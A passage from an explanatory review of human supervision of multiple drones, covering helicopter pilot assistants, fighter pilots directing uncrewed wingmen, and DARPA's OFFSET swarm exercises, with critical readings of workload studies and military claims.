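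Brand and Schulte examined 45 of the assistant's interventions in detail with the crews. The pilots felt supported in 84% of these cases and considered the intervention useful in 87%. They thought the type of help suited the situation in 93% of cases and the timing was right in 78%. They said the assistant took away too much work in 11% of cases and gave too little support in 14%.

According to Brand and Schulte, the assistant prevented the loss of the helicopter several times, for example by lowering the landing gear just before touchdown. But no crews flew the same missions without the assistant. Some pilots might have noticed in time that the landing gear was still up, and others might have checked it more carefully had they known there was no assistant on board. The trials show that the assistant can catch serious mistakes, but not whether crews make fewer of them overall with it.

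### When the assistant misreads the crew

The assistant cannot observe the pilot's thoughts, and the same behaviour can have several explanations. During the take-off under threat, the eye tracker showed the pilot looking at the helicopter's symbol on the map. The assistant inferred that the pilot was working out the helicopter's position, but a pilot planning the sharp turn ahead might look at the same spot.

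If the assistant overestimates the workload, it may take over a task that the pilot was about to do. In rare cases, a pilot and the assistant started the same task at the same time. The pilots found this confusing and lost time working out what had happened. Better eye tracking would not fully solve the problem, because a pilot decides to act slightly before making any detectable movement.

If the assistant underestimates the workload, an overloaded pilot gets another message to read, or no help at all. The pilots rated only interventions that took place, so their ratings reveal little about cases where the assistant failed to help. The estimate may be too low because the stored values describe the task, while its difficulty also depends on who is doing it and how tired they are. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Adaptive Pilot Assistance* page describes an assistant under development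 that also uses physiological measurements, which may help with this.

The pilots mostly found the assistant's behaviour understandable, but less predictable. This is hard to avoid because the help depends on an estimate the pilots cannot see, so the same forgotten checklist may lead to a hint on one flight and a takeover on the next. In 22% of the 45 cases, the pilots did not clearly understand which type of help they were getting. The researchers suggest announcing in advance who will do what, which should reduce surprises but also gives the crew more to listen to when they are busiest.

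### Lending drones to other units

The crew may not always need all three drones, while a convoy on the ground may have none. Roth and Schulte (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, studied a setup in which ground units can ask the helicopter crew for a drone. The crew keeps control of the drones and has to fit each request into its own mission. Lending a drone for ten minutes may leave the next stretch of the route unchecked or force another drone to detour.

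Ten military helicopter pilots each completed six missions of 10 to 15 minutes with three drones. The helicopter's flight path was fixed in advance so the pilots could concentrate on the drones. To handle the requests, they worked out the changes by hand, chose from a set of workable plans, or received the plan the software rated best, which they could accept or modify. At an unannounced moment in each mission, the simulation froze and the pilots had to mark the drones' positions on an empty map. They also drew an area around each position to show how unsure they were.

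| Measure | By hand | Choice of plans | One suggested plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload from requests (0 to 6) | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Response time | Baseline | 29% shorter | 34% shorter |
| Error in drone positions | Baseline | 3% smaller | 25% larger |
| Area of uncertainty | Baseline | 21% smaller | 30% larger |

Pilots had the lowest workload and responded fastest when they were given a single suggestion, but they knew less about where their drones were. They seem to have noticed this, since they drew larger areas of uncertainty. Roth and Schulte suspect that people remember a plan better if they had to think it through. This fits the maze study, in which operators took longer over each vehicle when the computer had picked it.

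Having a choice of plans raised the pilots' workload slightly, perhaps because they kept switching between plans and had to make sense of the map each time. The faster responses may be partly due to the screen layout, since pilots working by hand had to use buttons that were far apart, while the software's plans appeared in a single window.

These differences may be due to chance. Roth and Schulte say their results are not statistically significant, although they later use "significantly" to describe the differences in position error and response time. The workload ratings differed by at most half a point, while individual ratings typically varied by about one point around the average.

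For larger numbers of drones, Mendes Pedro and Schulte propose a system in which the pilot would choose a tactic, such as searching an area, and software would select the drones, divide the work and present a plan for approval. In an attack, the pilot would still have to confirm each target. The researchers have yet to test this with pilots. The possible loss of awareness in the results on shared drones is a reason to check how well pilots can still locate their drones after approving such a plan.

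### What a small group of pilots can show

Awareness may also suffer simply because there are more drones. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) had five military helicopter pilots, who were not flying the helicopter, give 44 tasks to a team that grew to seven drones. Eight times, the pilots were told to look at a particular drone, and an eye tracker recorded how long they took to find it. The typical time rose from 0.48 seconds with two drones to 0.80 with three. When pilots were unsure, they sometimes looked at the wrong drone first, often the one they had dealt with most recently.

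Shillig and colleagues conclude that pilots can keep track of far fewer drones than the five to seven they had expected, but the data only weakly support this. With four drones, the typical time fell back to 0.54 seconds, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The mistaken glances are more useful to a designer because they suggest that pilots may confuse two drones and give an order to the wrong one.

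Small studies are good at finding problems such as a pilot and an assistant starting the same task at once, because a single crew is enough to show that this can happen. Experienced military pilots are more likely than students to notice when a procedure would not work on a real mission, and in a simulator they can safely make mistakes that could kill them in flight.

Estimating how often something goes wrong takes many more cases. Even if none of the 45 interventions had done any harm and all were independent, a true harm rate of about 6% would still be compatible with that result at the usual 95% confidence level. The uncertainty is greater because the interventions came from only seven pilots. Comparing two designs is just as difficult with so few people, unless one design is much better. The trials can therefore help engineers improve an assistant, but they cannot show that it is safe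 enough to take over tasks in a real helicopter.

In *Potential of the Unmanned Wingman in Manned-Unmanned Teaming Tested in Flight*, Mehling, Viertler and Paul report flight trials by the German company ESG and the German armed forces in 2018. A 150-kilogram uncrewed helicopter flew ahead of a crewed one and sent video of a landing zone to the commander's display. In formation, the two came within 100 metres of each other. The crew felt more comfortable at close range, where they could see small changes in the drone's flight path through the window.

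However, an engineer at a control station in the cabin operated the drone, not the commander. The engineer had a higher risk of motion sickness because the camera picture moved independently of the helicopter. A team at a ground station monitored the drone and had to approve the engineer's instructions. The flight trials thus needed a dedicated operator on board and a team on the ground for one drone, whereas the commander in the Munich simulator directs three.

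## Fighter pilots directing uncrewed wingmen

A single-seat fighter has no room for a separate drone operator like the one who sat in the cabin during the German helicopter trials. Under the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, the pilot will direct semi-autonomous jets while flying and possibly fighting. These drones carry extra sensors and weapons and are cheap enough to risk in combat. The F-22 should be the first fighter to work with them, by the end of the decade, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. Cristina Stassis of Military Times reports that the Air Force wants 500 of the drones ready for combat by 2032 and 1,000 in all.

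One reason to supervise drones from the cockpit is that an enemy may cut the radio link to a distant control room. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*, Major General Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, argues that losing the link is less likely when the person giving the orders is flying next to the drone. He also rules out fully autonomous drones as incompatible with the American way of war.

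The pilot directs the drones by task-based guidance, as in the Munich helicopter simulator. Weapons are a special case. In July 2026, a YFQ-44A, the drone that Anduril builds for the programme, fired a missile at a digital target, and Air Force Materiel Command stressed that humans retain oversight of weapon release. That wording does not specify whether a person must approve each shot or can only veto it.

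A pilot's fan-out is lower than a dedicated supervisor's because the pilot must also attend to the fighter. The drones in the earlier example each need 30 seconds of attention in every 210, so a supervisor with no other duties could handle seven. A pilot who spends half the time on the fighter has 105 seconds left in each cycle, enough for three drones.

Even three may be too many, because a fight takes all of the pilot's attention for a while rather than half of every minute. If an attack lasts four minutes, even a single drone will exceed its three-minute neglect time. The pilot's longest stretch without a free moment therefore matters as much as the average workload.

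### Three flights with one drone each

In October 2025, an F-22 pilot over the Nevada Test and Training Range used a tablet to control an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet drone that General Atomics makes and uses as a stand-in for future combat drones. Defense One (2025) reports that General Atomics paid for the demonstration from its own research budget and believed it was the first of its kind with an F-22. Lockheed Martin (2025), whose Skunk Works division led the test, says the pilot sent "control directions" through an open interface in the cockpit, a phrase that could mean anything from ordering a whole patrol to steering the drone turn by turn.

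General Atomics' vice president of advanced programs has admitted that it is really hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons, according to SlashGear, which cites a report in The War Zone.

The next flight, in February 2026 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, again paired an F-22 with an MQ-20. This time, government autonomy software ran on the fighter, and the pilot used Autonodyne's Bashi interface. AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026) lists the pilot's orders as tactical manoeuvres, combat patrols, simulated engagements of threats and changes to the drone's waypoints. The pilot could therefore assign whole tasks and correct details, a combination that improved performance in Rudnick's reconnaissance experiments. The published accounts give no figure for how often the pilot had to correct the drone.

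In the most recent reported flight in the series, in October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, one of the programme's own aircraft rather than a stand-in. The pilot gave broad instructions, which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks in real time, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Airforce Technology reports that the Air Force has not disclosed the specific manoeuvres or combat tasks, or given details of the autonomy software.

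Tests like these can show that the radio link works, that the software can carry out orders and that a pilot can give them from a fighter. But none of the three flights tested control of several drones. With only one drone in the air, no drone had to wait for another, and the pilot could not send an order to the wrong one. *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) mentions that Airbus has guided five target drones in real flight, but from a command aircraft, not a fighter.

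In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*, Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, says the Air Force will also use exercises with the drones to study how human aviators respond. He expects to learn how changes in the autonomy software affect the pilot in charge and aircrew training. If these effects are large, the number of drones a pilot can safely supervise may change from one software version to the next.

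### A larger number than the Air Force expected

Since 2022, Air Force leaders had suggested pairing each fighter with two to five drones, most likely two. In January 2025, nine months before the first of these flights, Kunkel said that testing and simulations pointed to larger ratios. He credited fairly simple autonomy, with only a little artificial intelligence, for reducing the pilot's workload enough to make this possible. The exact number is classified.

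On the same day, Lockheed Martin's chief executive, Jim Taiclet, told investors that an F-35 could already control up to eight drones. A 2022 paper from the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies had recommended six or seven.

These figures may be right, but outsiders cannot check them, and "control" can mean very different amounts of work, as it did for the drone operators that Porat and colleagues studied. A pilot has much less to do when eight drones follow the fighter until called on than when each one is hunting a target. Taiclet also had a commercial interest, since his company sells the F-35. Kunkel's claim is more useful because it concerns whether pilots can use the drones effectively, but judging it would require knowing how well the pilots flew and fought while controlling them.

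### What supervising does to the flying

In *Effects of UAV Supervisory Control on F-18 Formation Flight Performance*, McMullen and Grass (2013) at the US Naval Postgraduate School directly measured how supervising UAVs affects a pilot's flying. They based their design on a driving experiment in which people talking on a hands-free phone fell further behind the car in front. They had 34 fighter aviators follow a computer-controlled leader in a Navy F-18 simulator, at an assigned position that put the two cockpits about 80 feet apart.

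Each participant flew three measured sessions of five minutes. In the first, they only flew in formation. In another, they also had to find a ground target with the jet's infrared targeting pod, a job they knew well. In the remaining session, they supervised six simulated drones on a tablet at the left edge of the cockpit.

The drone task was to find and destroy a missile battery at one of four sites. The pilot dragged a line on the tablet to send a reconnaissance drone to a site, and its symbol turned green when a picture was ready. The pilot opened the picture, zoomed in and marked the site as a threat or safe. After finding the launchers, the pilot sent in attack drones, and the simulation always destroyed the first two. The pilot had to send more, check the damage on a new picture and, if a launcher was still standing, attack again. The task took at least 36 actions on the tablet, and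 76% of participants completed it.

The researchers left out one participant who had not kept close formation as instructed. The results for the other 33 were as follows:

| Distance behind the leader | Formation only | With targeting pod | With six drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 166 feet | 238 feet | 281 feet |
| Average variation within a session (standard deviation) | 75 feet | 100 feet | 129 feet |
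| Median pilot | 152 feet | 226 feet | 227 feet |

Both extra tasks clearly made the flying worse. McMullen and Grass also conclude that the drones were significantly harder to combine with flying than the targeting pod, and the averages support this. But the medians in the table, which come from their figures for individual pilots, show that the typical pilot fell back by the same distance in both cases. Twelve of the 33 pilots stayed closer to the leader with the drones than with the pod. The higher average for the drones is largely due to three pilots who trailed by more than 650 feet. Among the 25 participants who used one of the two types of simulator, the difference between the drones and the pod was not significant.

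Most of these pilots coped with six drones about as well as with a familiar sensor, but a few lost the formation. An air force deciding how many drones to assign each pilot should worry about those few, whose difficulties are hard to see in an average.

Falling back may have been sensible, because a larger gap gives the pilot more time to look down at a tablet without hitting the leader. But it would be a problem on a mission that needs the aircraft close together. The distance also became less steady. With real drones, the aircraft nearby may have no pilot to take evasive action. The War Zone quotes Derek Brannon, a US Marine Corps aviation planner, as saying there is still much to learn about flying such a drone next to an F-35 and "not hitting each other".

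The participants had between 400 and 3,200 flight hours, and the researchers found no evidence that those with more hours kept better formation while supervising the drones. Practice with the drones might have helped more, since everyone had years of experience with targeting pods but only a short introduction to the tablet.

The measurements were rough because the simulators could not export their data. The researchers instead replayed each session, noted the distance every six seconds and smoothed out jumps that they blamed on the recording system. They report that most of the differences were also significant in the unsmoothed data.

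### Three drones in an air battle

*Reshaping Airpower* (Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues, 2020) describes the Autonomy for Air Combat Missions (ATACM) study, in which nine experienced former military pilots each flew a fighter in a virtual cockpit while commanding three drones. They had ten minutes to destroy four enemy aircraft before a friendly bomber arrived and became a target. Each pilot flew four trials after practice. They could give a drone anything from a simple instruction such as "turn left" to a complex one such as "attack target".

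Andrews and colleagues used videos of the trials to build a computer model of the pilot's work. They took the duration of each task and the chance of success from the videos, and scored each task for its demands on seeing, hearing, thinking and moving. When tasks overlap, their scores add up. Earlier research suggested that a person becomes overloaded at about 60 points.

They then ran the model 1,000 times with the drones and compared the results with those from a version that had only the fighter. With the drones, an average of 1.58 of the four enemies survived, and the pilot's side destroyed all four in 18.4% of runs. Without them, an average of 3.78 survived and the fighter never destroyed all four. The average workload was 42 points with the drones and 34 without.

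In a typical run with the drones, the workload rose above the limit twice, both times when a radio message had arrived. At the first peak, of 61 points, the pilot was also scanning the surroundings, steering and checking whether an attack had succeeded. In a typical run without drones, the peak was 47. Andrews and colleagues conclude that communication may suffer or be delayed during a fight, and that someone or something else may have to handle part of it. This would also affect the drones if they need a decision from the pilot.

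Reducing how often pilots must decide whether to override a drone could also lower their load. In the model, each such decision adds about 11 points, while giving a drone an order adds about 7, with little difference between broad and detailed orders. A drone that often leaves its pilot wondering whether to step in could therefore be more tiring than one that needs frequent orders.

All these workload figures depend on scores that the researchers assigned, as they did not measure the nine pilots' workload for the model. The difference between a peak of 61 and a limit of 60 is too small to show whether the pilot would be overloaded. The model is more useful for showing when work builds up than for deciding whether three drones are too many. The comparison of enemies destroyed is also one-sided, because one fighter fought four opponents alone. It shows the value of three extra armed aircraft,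 but not whether one pilot can use them as well as three more pilots could.

### Giving orders to one aircraft or to a team

A pilot could save time and attention by giving one order to the whole team. Researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich tested this in a fast-jet simulator with eight German Air Force aviators from Eurofighter and Tornado crews.

In earlier fast-jet experiments at the university, the drones divided a team's task by negotiating among themselves. Heilemann and colleagues report that this reduced the pilots' awareness and control and made them complacent. In the newer design, a single planner on board the fighter divides the work and shows the result as a timeline for each aircraft. The pilot can give a task to the team and let the planner choose which aircraft does it and when, or can choose the aircraft, the task's place in that aircraft's list or the exact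 starting time.

The first experiment compared the planner with planning by hand. In each of four missions, the pilots had to reconnoitre and attack targets and deal with missile sites that appeared without warning. For tasks in general, using the planner was only 0.9 seconds faster on average, excluding cases that took longer than 20 seconds. Most of these involved planning by hand when other tasks depended on the new one. The planner adjusted the dependent tasks automatically, so it saved much more time in such situations.

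Orders to the team saved even more time. When a situation required several aircraft to cooperate, planning took 9.5 seconds less with a team order than with separate orders to each aircraft. Pilots used team orders in 81% of these situations. For simpler tasks that needed only one aircraft, they mostly preferred to choose the aircraft themselves and decide where the task went in its schedule.

The team orders produced 105 tasks for individual aircraft, and pilots later reassigned nine of them. In all nine cases, the planner had given the task to the pilot's own fighter, and the pilot did not want it. A planner that treats the fighter as another team member may assign work to the only person supervising the team.

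Mistakes were also easier to fix with the planner, which flagged conflicts immediately. Pilots took about 180 seconds to find and correct an error when planning by hand, long enough for a drone to fly far in the wrong direction, and about 20 seconds with the planner. They made only three errors by hand and two with the planner, too few for a firm comparison.

In a second experiment, each pilot flew six full missions with different mixes of aircraft. They completed all of them, and none felt overwhelmed. But the researchers had deliberately made the simulator easy to fly. They automated much of the radar work and navigation, on the assumption that future fighters would need little manual flying, and the pilots used the autopilot more than 70% of the time. Heilemann and colleagues expected that, in most situations, directing the drones would be about as complex as directing them from a ground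 control station. The results therefore show what pilots can manage when flying takes little of their attention, so they do not contradict the results from the Navy simulator, where pilots constantly had to attend to flying.

The pilots also trusted the drones and spent little effort checking them. This did no harm in the experiment, but the researchers say that future studies should include failures of the planner and the drones to make the system more realistic. They also found that giving orders may take too long in a critical moment, even though the planner saves 9.5 seconds on a team order.

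A display can at least help the pilot see more quickly whether an order is needed. Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026) of the German Aerospace Center worked with fighter pilots on one such display, described in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*. It shows the expected success rate of the drones' mission, with bars for risk and for progress towards the objectives. Icons below the bars cover details such as timing or danger to the drones. Grey means all is well, yellow means a moderate problem and red means a serious one. If a missile site appears near the target, the software suggests new plans and the pilot compares them side by side.

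A pilot could take in such a screen between manoeuvres, but a drone with an undetected fault, such as the frozen camera in the flood search, would still have a grey icon. Ernst and colleagues have not yet evaluated the design with fighter pilots.

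## One commander and a swarm of more than 100 robots

A fighter pilot has to supervise drones in between flying and fighting. In the OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET), run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the supervisor directed more than 100 robots without also having to fly an aircraft. The programme began in 2017 and included six field exercises at mock towns where the US military trains for urban combat. The last took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

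Two teams each built a complete swarm of small drones and ground robots. Raytheon BBN led one, with Oregon State University and the company SIFT, and Northrop Grumman led the other. Raytheon BBN's robots cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. The robots had to search the town for clues, find a high-value target and secure it. Printed codes on walls and boxes represented clues, civilians, enemies and bombs, so a robot's camera only had to read a code, which is much easier than recognising a person. Some of the mock enemies and bombs could also disable a nearby robot over Bluetooth until a "medic" revived it.

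### One order for many robots

At 30 seconds per robot, the figure in the fan-out example, a supervisor would need 50 minutes to attend to each of 100 robots once. The drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so the supervisor had to give orders to groups of robots.

Raytheon BBN's supervisor, whom the team called the swarm commander, wore a virtual reality headset and looked down on a three-dimensional model of the town. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes how the commander ordered a search of the outside of a building. The commander pointed at the building and picked the tactic "Surveil" from a menu. A central program, the dispatcher, then chose nearby vehicles with the right equipment, which were drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera. Each drone planned its own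 route, climbed above the rooftops, flew to the building and came down to look for codes.

The dispatcher kept the vehicles apart for some tactics, while for others the vehicles exchanged positions and avoided each other. When a drone's battery ran low, another could take over its task. Drones that had finished flew back to the launch area, and ground robots waited in place for a new order.

Most of these orders came from a mission plan that the team wrote beforehand, tried out in simulation and divided into phases. The commander started each phase with a signal, and a few signals could send out the whole swarm.

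Northrop Grumman's system assigned jobs through a kind of auction, which Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) describe in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*. The operator drew a tactic's symbol on a map, and software broke the tactic into jobs. An "overhead scan", for example, became a set of regions that each needed a drone. The software announced the jobs by radio, and each robot replied with a score based on its distance from the job, its battery and its condition. A central program used the scores to assign the jobs. Taranta and colleagues considered letting the robots settle the assignments among themselves, but a central program makes it clearer which robot will do what and puts less traffic on the radio network. The robots still shared whatever they found and relayed messages for each other when buildings blocked the signal.

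Orders like these can let a supervisor direct 50 robots as quickly as five, but the number of problems still grows with the number of robots. If one robot in 20 gets stuck, a supervisor directing 100 robots will have five stuck ones, each of which may need separate attention.

### Drawing where the swarm should spend its time

Another group in the programme, led from Northwestern University, dropped the menu of tactics. Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems*, object that a "playbook" limits the operator to behaviours defined in advance. In their system, the operator shades a map on a touchscreen to mark areas the swarm should explore or avoid. The robots then spend time in each area in proportion to its importance.

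Suppose the supervisor of the flood search has 40 drones and shades the map to give the village three-quarters of the total importance and the fields one quarter. On average, 30 drones will be over the village and 10 over the fields. If half the drones fail, the remaining 20 will settle at 15 over the village and five over the fields without a new order.

To achieve this, the software compares the drawing with a record of where the swarm has been. It breaks both into spatial patterns, from coarse to fine, much as one can break a sound into low and high notes, and adds up the differences:

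mismatch = Σ wₖ (cₖ − φₖ)²

Here φₖ is the strength of pattern k in the drawing, and cₖ is its strength in the swarm's movements, averaged over time and over all the robots. The weight wₖ is smaller for finer patterns. Each robot calculates movements that reduce the mismatch, and the robots exchange their values of cₖ by radio. Because cₖ is an average, the target does not depend on the number of robots. A robot that loses contact tries to match the whole drawing by itself.

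If half the drones are lost, the rest still divide their time among places in the same proportions, but each place gets only half as much attention. The supervisor still has to notice when that is no longer enough. The method also suits searching better than some other jobs. A few of OFFSET's mock hazards required several robots with particular equipment to act at the same moment, and a map of where to spend time does not specify that.

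Meyer and colleagues tested the method with up to 50 simulated robots and with a smaller team in the field. An earlier version, described in Prabhakar, Abraham and colleagues' *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), ran on four rovers at OFFSET's third field exercise. These tests show that the same kind of order works for swarms of different sizes. The developers expect it to lower the operator's workload too, but they left that question to later work.

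### Overload about 3% of the time

At the last exercise, Adams and colleagues measured the workload of Raytheon BBN's commanders. There were only two, and both had helped develop the system since the programme began. They normally took turns, and each spent three to eight hours a week using the headset and its controls.

The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software used these signals to estimate how much thinking, listening, speaking and moving the work demanded. It combined these estimates into a score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue.

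Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates reached the overload level, which is 3.1%. Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. The share varied widely between shifts, and it did not rise with the size of the swarm:

| Shift in November 2021 | Commander | Vehicles available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
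| 11th, 3 p.m. | First | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14th | First | Up to 93 real, plus simulated | 0.5% |
| 16th | Second | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17th, noon | Second | Up to 125 simulated, later 81 real and 30 simulated | 6.1% |
| 18th, 10 a.m. | Second | 27 real | 2.3% |

The highest share came one afternoon in a hotel conference room, when the commander supervised 26 simulated vehicles. Three days later, the same commander had far less trouble, although the real vehicles alone numbered more than three times as many.

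The table also shows that, in the shifts with workload data and one commander, the swarms that went out exceeded 100 vehicles only when simulated ones were included. The plan for the 17th listed 118 real vehicles, but the radio network failed and the team later restarted with 81. Simulated vehicles are easier to supervise in one respect, because they never block each other. Taranta and colleagues report that Northrop Grumman's team reached a larger number without simulated vehicles at the same exercise, with one user controlling 84 air and 90 ground vehicles.

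The 3% figure is less precise than it looks. The software could not measure the commanders' visual workload because the headset had no eye tracker. Adams and colleagues instead used a fixed value from a model of one person supervising one large drone. That value did not rise when 90 vehicles were moving at once, and the first commander considered visual demands the largest part of the workload. The noise meter also kept failing. Even in the five shifts where it worked part of the time, it supplied only 22% of the readings, and the researchers replaced the rest with random values around the average.

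Other errors pushed the score up. Stress raises the heart rate, which the software partly counted as physical effort. At the start of the shift on the 16th, it estimated the second commander's physical workload at 61. Adams and colleagues attribute this to stress, since the commander was not moving enough to explain the score. The commanders' own ratings were generally lower than the software's estimates, averaging 33 against 47.

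It is also unclear how well the commanders did. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but give no score for the clues found or the time taken. The 3% describes how hard two experts were working, but it cannot show how many robots they could supervise before their results got worse.

### What set off the overload

Overload was more frequent in the first 35 minutes of the shift on the 16th, when senior visitors were watching. It appeared in 16% of the estimates from that period, compared with 5% during the rest of the shift. The team wanted to keep as many robots moving as possible and planned to send all 91 real vehicles out at once. Many of them blocked each other around the launch area. Commanders normally give the vehicles time to sort this out by themselves, but with visitors watching, the second commander began issuing new orders early.

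The commander also had to work out what had happened to the vehicles. Drones flew back to the launch area both when they had finished and when a mock hazard had put them out of action, so the commander could not tell from a drone's return which had happened. The longest period of overload that day lasted just over three and a half minutes and came while the commander was checking how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. A safe state can create work for the supervisor if several problems lead to it.

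On the 17th, the network failed repeatedly during the first hour and a half. The longest overload of the exercise lasted four and a quarter minutes. It came while the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated vehicles and the commander was trying to issue orders that did not go through. Later in that shift, the commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles on tasks, and the estimates mostly stayed in the normal range.

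Network trouble also made the map unreliable. The first commander recalled that the team once kept sending vehicles out even though the positions on the map were at least half a minute old. "We were flying blind," the commander said. The frozen camera in the flood search was a smaller version of this problem, though the swarm commander at least knew that the map was out of date.

Both commanders found it tiring to pick vehicles one by one. They normally left this to the dispatcher, but it did not distinguish between real and simulated vehicles. In one shift, the first commander had orders to launch only simulated drones from the staging area, where launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The commander had to check the vehicles individually and described being "red lined" when this kind of work went on without a break. Orders to groups no longer save attention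 when the supervisor has to handle robots one at a time.

A more recent experiment is consistent with this. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), operators' heart rate and skin response rose when something they needed was missing and they had to send robots to look for alternatives. Both stayed fairly steady during tasks the robots could start straight away.

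Talking to colleagues also added to the load. One commander mentioned a team member who switched rapidly between asking for information and asking for new tasks.

### The people behind the commander

Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* describes commanders "single-handedly" deploying and controlling groups of up to 250 vehicles at once. In most shifts, only the commander gave orders to the swarm, but many other people made those orders possible, and some of them did work that a supervisor would otherwise do.

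Northrop Grumman's team set out its division of labour openly. Taranta and colleagues list five roles, which they settled on over several exercises according to how much one person could handle without becoming overloaded. Confusingly, their "swarm commander" does not command the swarm. The person who does is the operator. Adams and colleagues do not give a similar list, but their account mentions people doing most of the same jobs:

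| Role in Northrop Grumman's team | What the person does | Who did similar work for Raytheon BBN |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm commander | Sets objectives, makes the plan and changes it during the mission | A team member who chose the mission plan and tactics |
| Swarm operator | Turns the plan into orders to the swarm | The commander whose workload the researchers measured |
| Swarm health engineer | Watches the network and individual robots, and fixes faults remotely | Team members who restarted the network, dispatcher and vehicles |
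| Field operations officer | Organises launch, recovery, repairs and safety | No one person named |
| Field support | Recovers robots and prepares them to go out again | Safety spotters and people who changed batteries |

The first row matters most for the claim that one person supervised the swarm. Raytheon BBN's commander often carried out somebody else's decision, such as to search a particular building, and also took instructions from the team leader. Deciding what the swarm should do next is a large part of supervising it. The measured workload includes the effort of listening to these instructions but leaves out much of the effort of deciding what they should be.

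Other people gave less obvious help. A person playing the medic walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive drones, but had to wait until enough of them had landed to do this safely. The off-duty commander often helped set out the vehicles before a shift. The researcher who measured the workload also relayed radio messages to and from the commander.

Better equipment would eliminate some of these jobs. Longer-lasting batteries would require fewer people to change them, and Taranta and colleagues expect the need for field support to fall as the technology matures. They also consider the field operations officer partly a product of how DARPA ran the exercises. Planning and dealing with faults are harder to eliminate. If there were one commander, one operator and one health engineer, Northrop Grumman's 174 vehicles would come to 58 per person, which is still remarkable but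 a third of the headline figure.

The university's figure of 250 vehicles at once also exceeds anything in the workload data. Raytheon BBN's largest shift, on the afternoon of the 18th, had 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles, and 110 of them went out. Two commanders shared that swarm, each taking one side of the town.

The researchers had workload data for only one of the two commanders that afternoon. That commander never reached overload and felt that sharing had made the work easier. The other felt it had become harder, because they had to talk more and work out which of them had caused whatever was happening near the boundary. The network was down for part of the shift, so that afternoon was a poor test of whether two commanders are better than one.

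### When the swarm grows or shrinks

The number of robots in a swarm can change quickly. On the 16th, mock hazards disabled many of the vehicles soon after launch, and the medic later brought drones back in batches. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) examines how such changes affect the person watching.

In two online studies, 34 people watched a series of seven-second clips of drones in four colours flocking across a map. In each clip, one drone vanished after two to four seconds. After each clip, the participants named the missing drone's colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The first study had 16 participants and swarms of four to 20 drones, and the number of drones stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. The second had 18 participants and swarms of eight to 24, with changes of up to 16.

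After a small decrease in the number of drones, people tended to rate their workload as high as or higher than when the number had stayed the same. For example, a clip with ten drones typically felt no easier after one with 12 than after another with ten. After a small increase, the ratings were usually the same or lower. Hunt and colleagues conclude that some of the strain of a larger swarm lingers, and that people can adjust to a larger swarm gradually. Small changes had little effect on how often participants named the right colour.

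When the number of drones changed by eight or more, the lingering and easing-in effects on workload faded. Accuracy now fell after an increase and improved after a decrease. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change startles people into starting afresh. They count this as support for their third hypothesis, which was that workload would differ more from the baseline after larger changes, but it differed less.

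The ratings may have a simpler explanation. Someone who has just given a clip a 5 may give the next one a 5 too if it looks similar, and reconsider only when the swarm is obviously larger or smaller. That would produce the same pattern without any lingering strain. The effects were modest, and the paper reports no significance tests, so it is too early to base a swarm's design on them.

Hunt and colleagues suggest adding robots in small steps and using larger changes to clear the lingering strain. The advice on small steps fits what happened at Fort Campbell, where launching everything at once caused trouble, although that was because vehicles blocked each other. Larger changes are riskier, since a sudden increase also made people less accurate. People watching the clips had to keep track of the drones by eye, whereas the OFFSET commander's display counted the available vehicles automatically.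 Hunt and colleagues point out that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

### Recent military claims

Armed forces now claim to use similar methods outside exercises, but they give much less detail about how well they work. *Multi-drone control* (2026), an official announcement published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in November, describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software plans collision-free routes for a group of cargo drones. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, and the operator takes manual control for the final minutes. If every drone needs this, the operator has to bring them in one at a time, which limits the size of the group. The ministry says that deliveries by one battalion doubled within a month, but it is promoting its own technology and gives neither the starting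 figure nor the number of drones per operator. China's claim is more specific but has less evidence behind it. The state broadcaster CCTV showed a system called Atlas, in which one person is said to direct up to 96 drones from a single command vehicle. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* notes that all the information comes from Chinese state media and experts with ties to the state, and that nobody has independently verified it.

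## One pilot responsible for a fleet of civil drones

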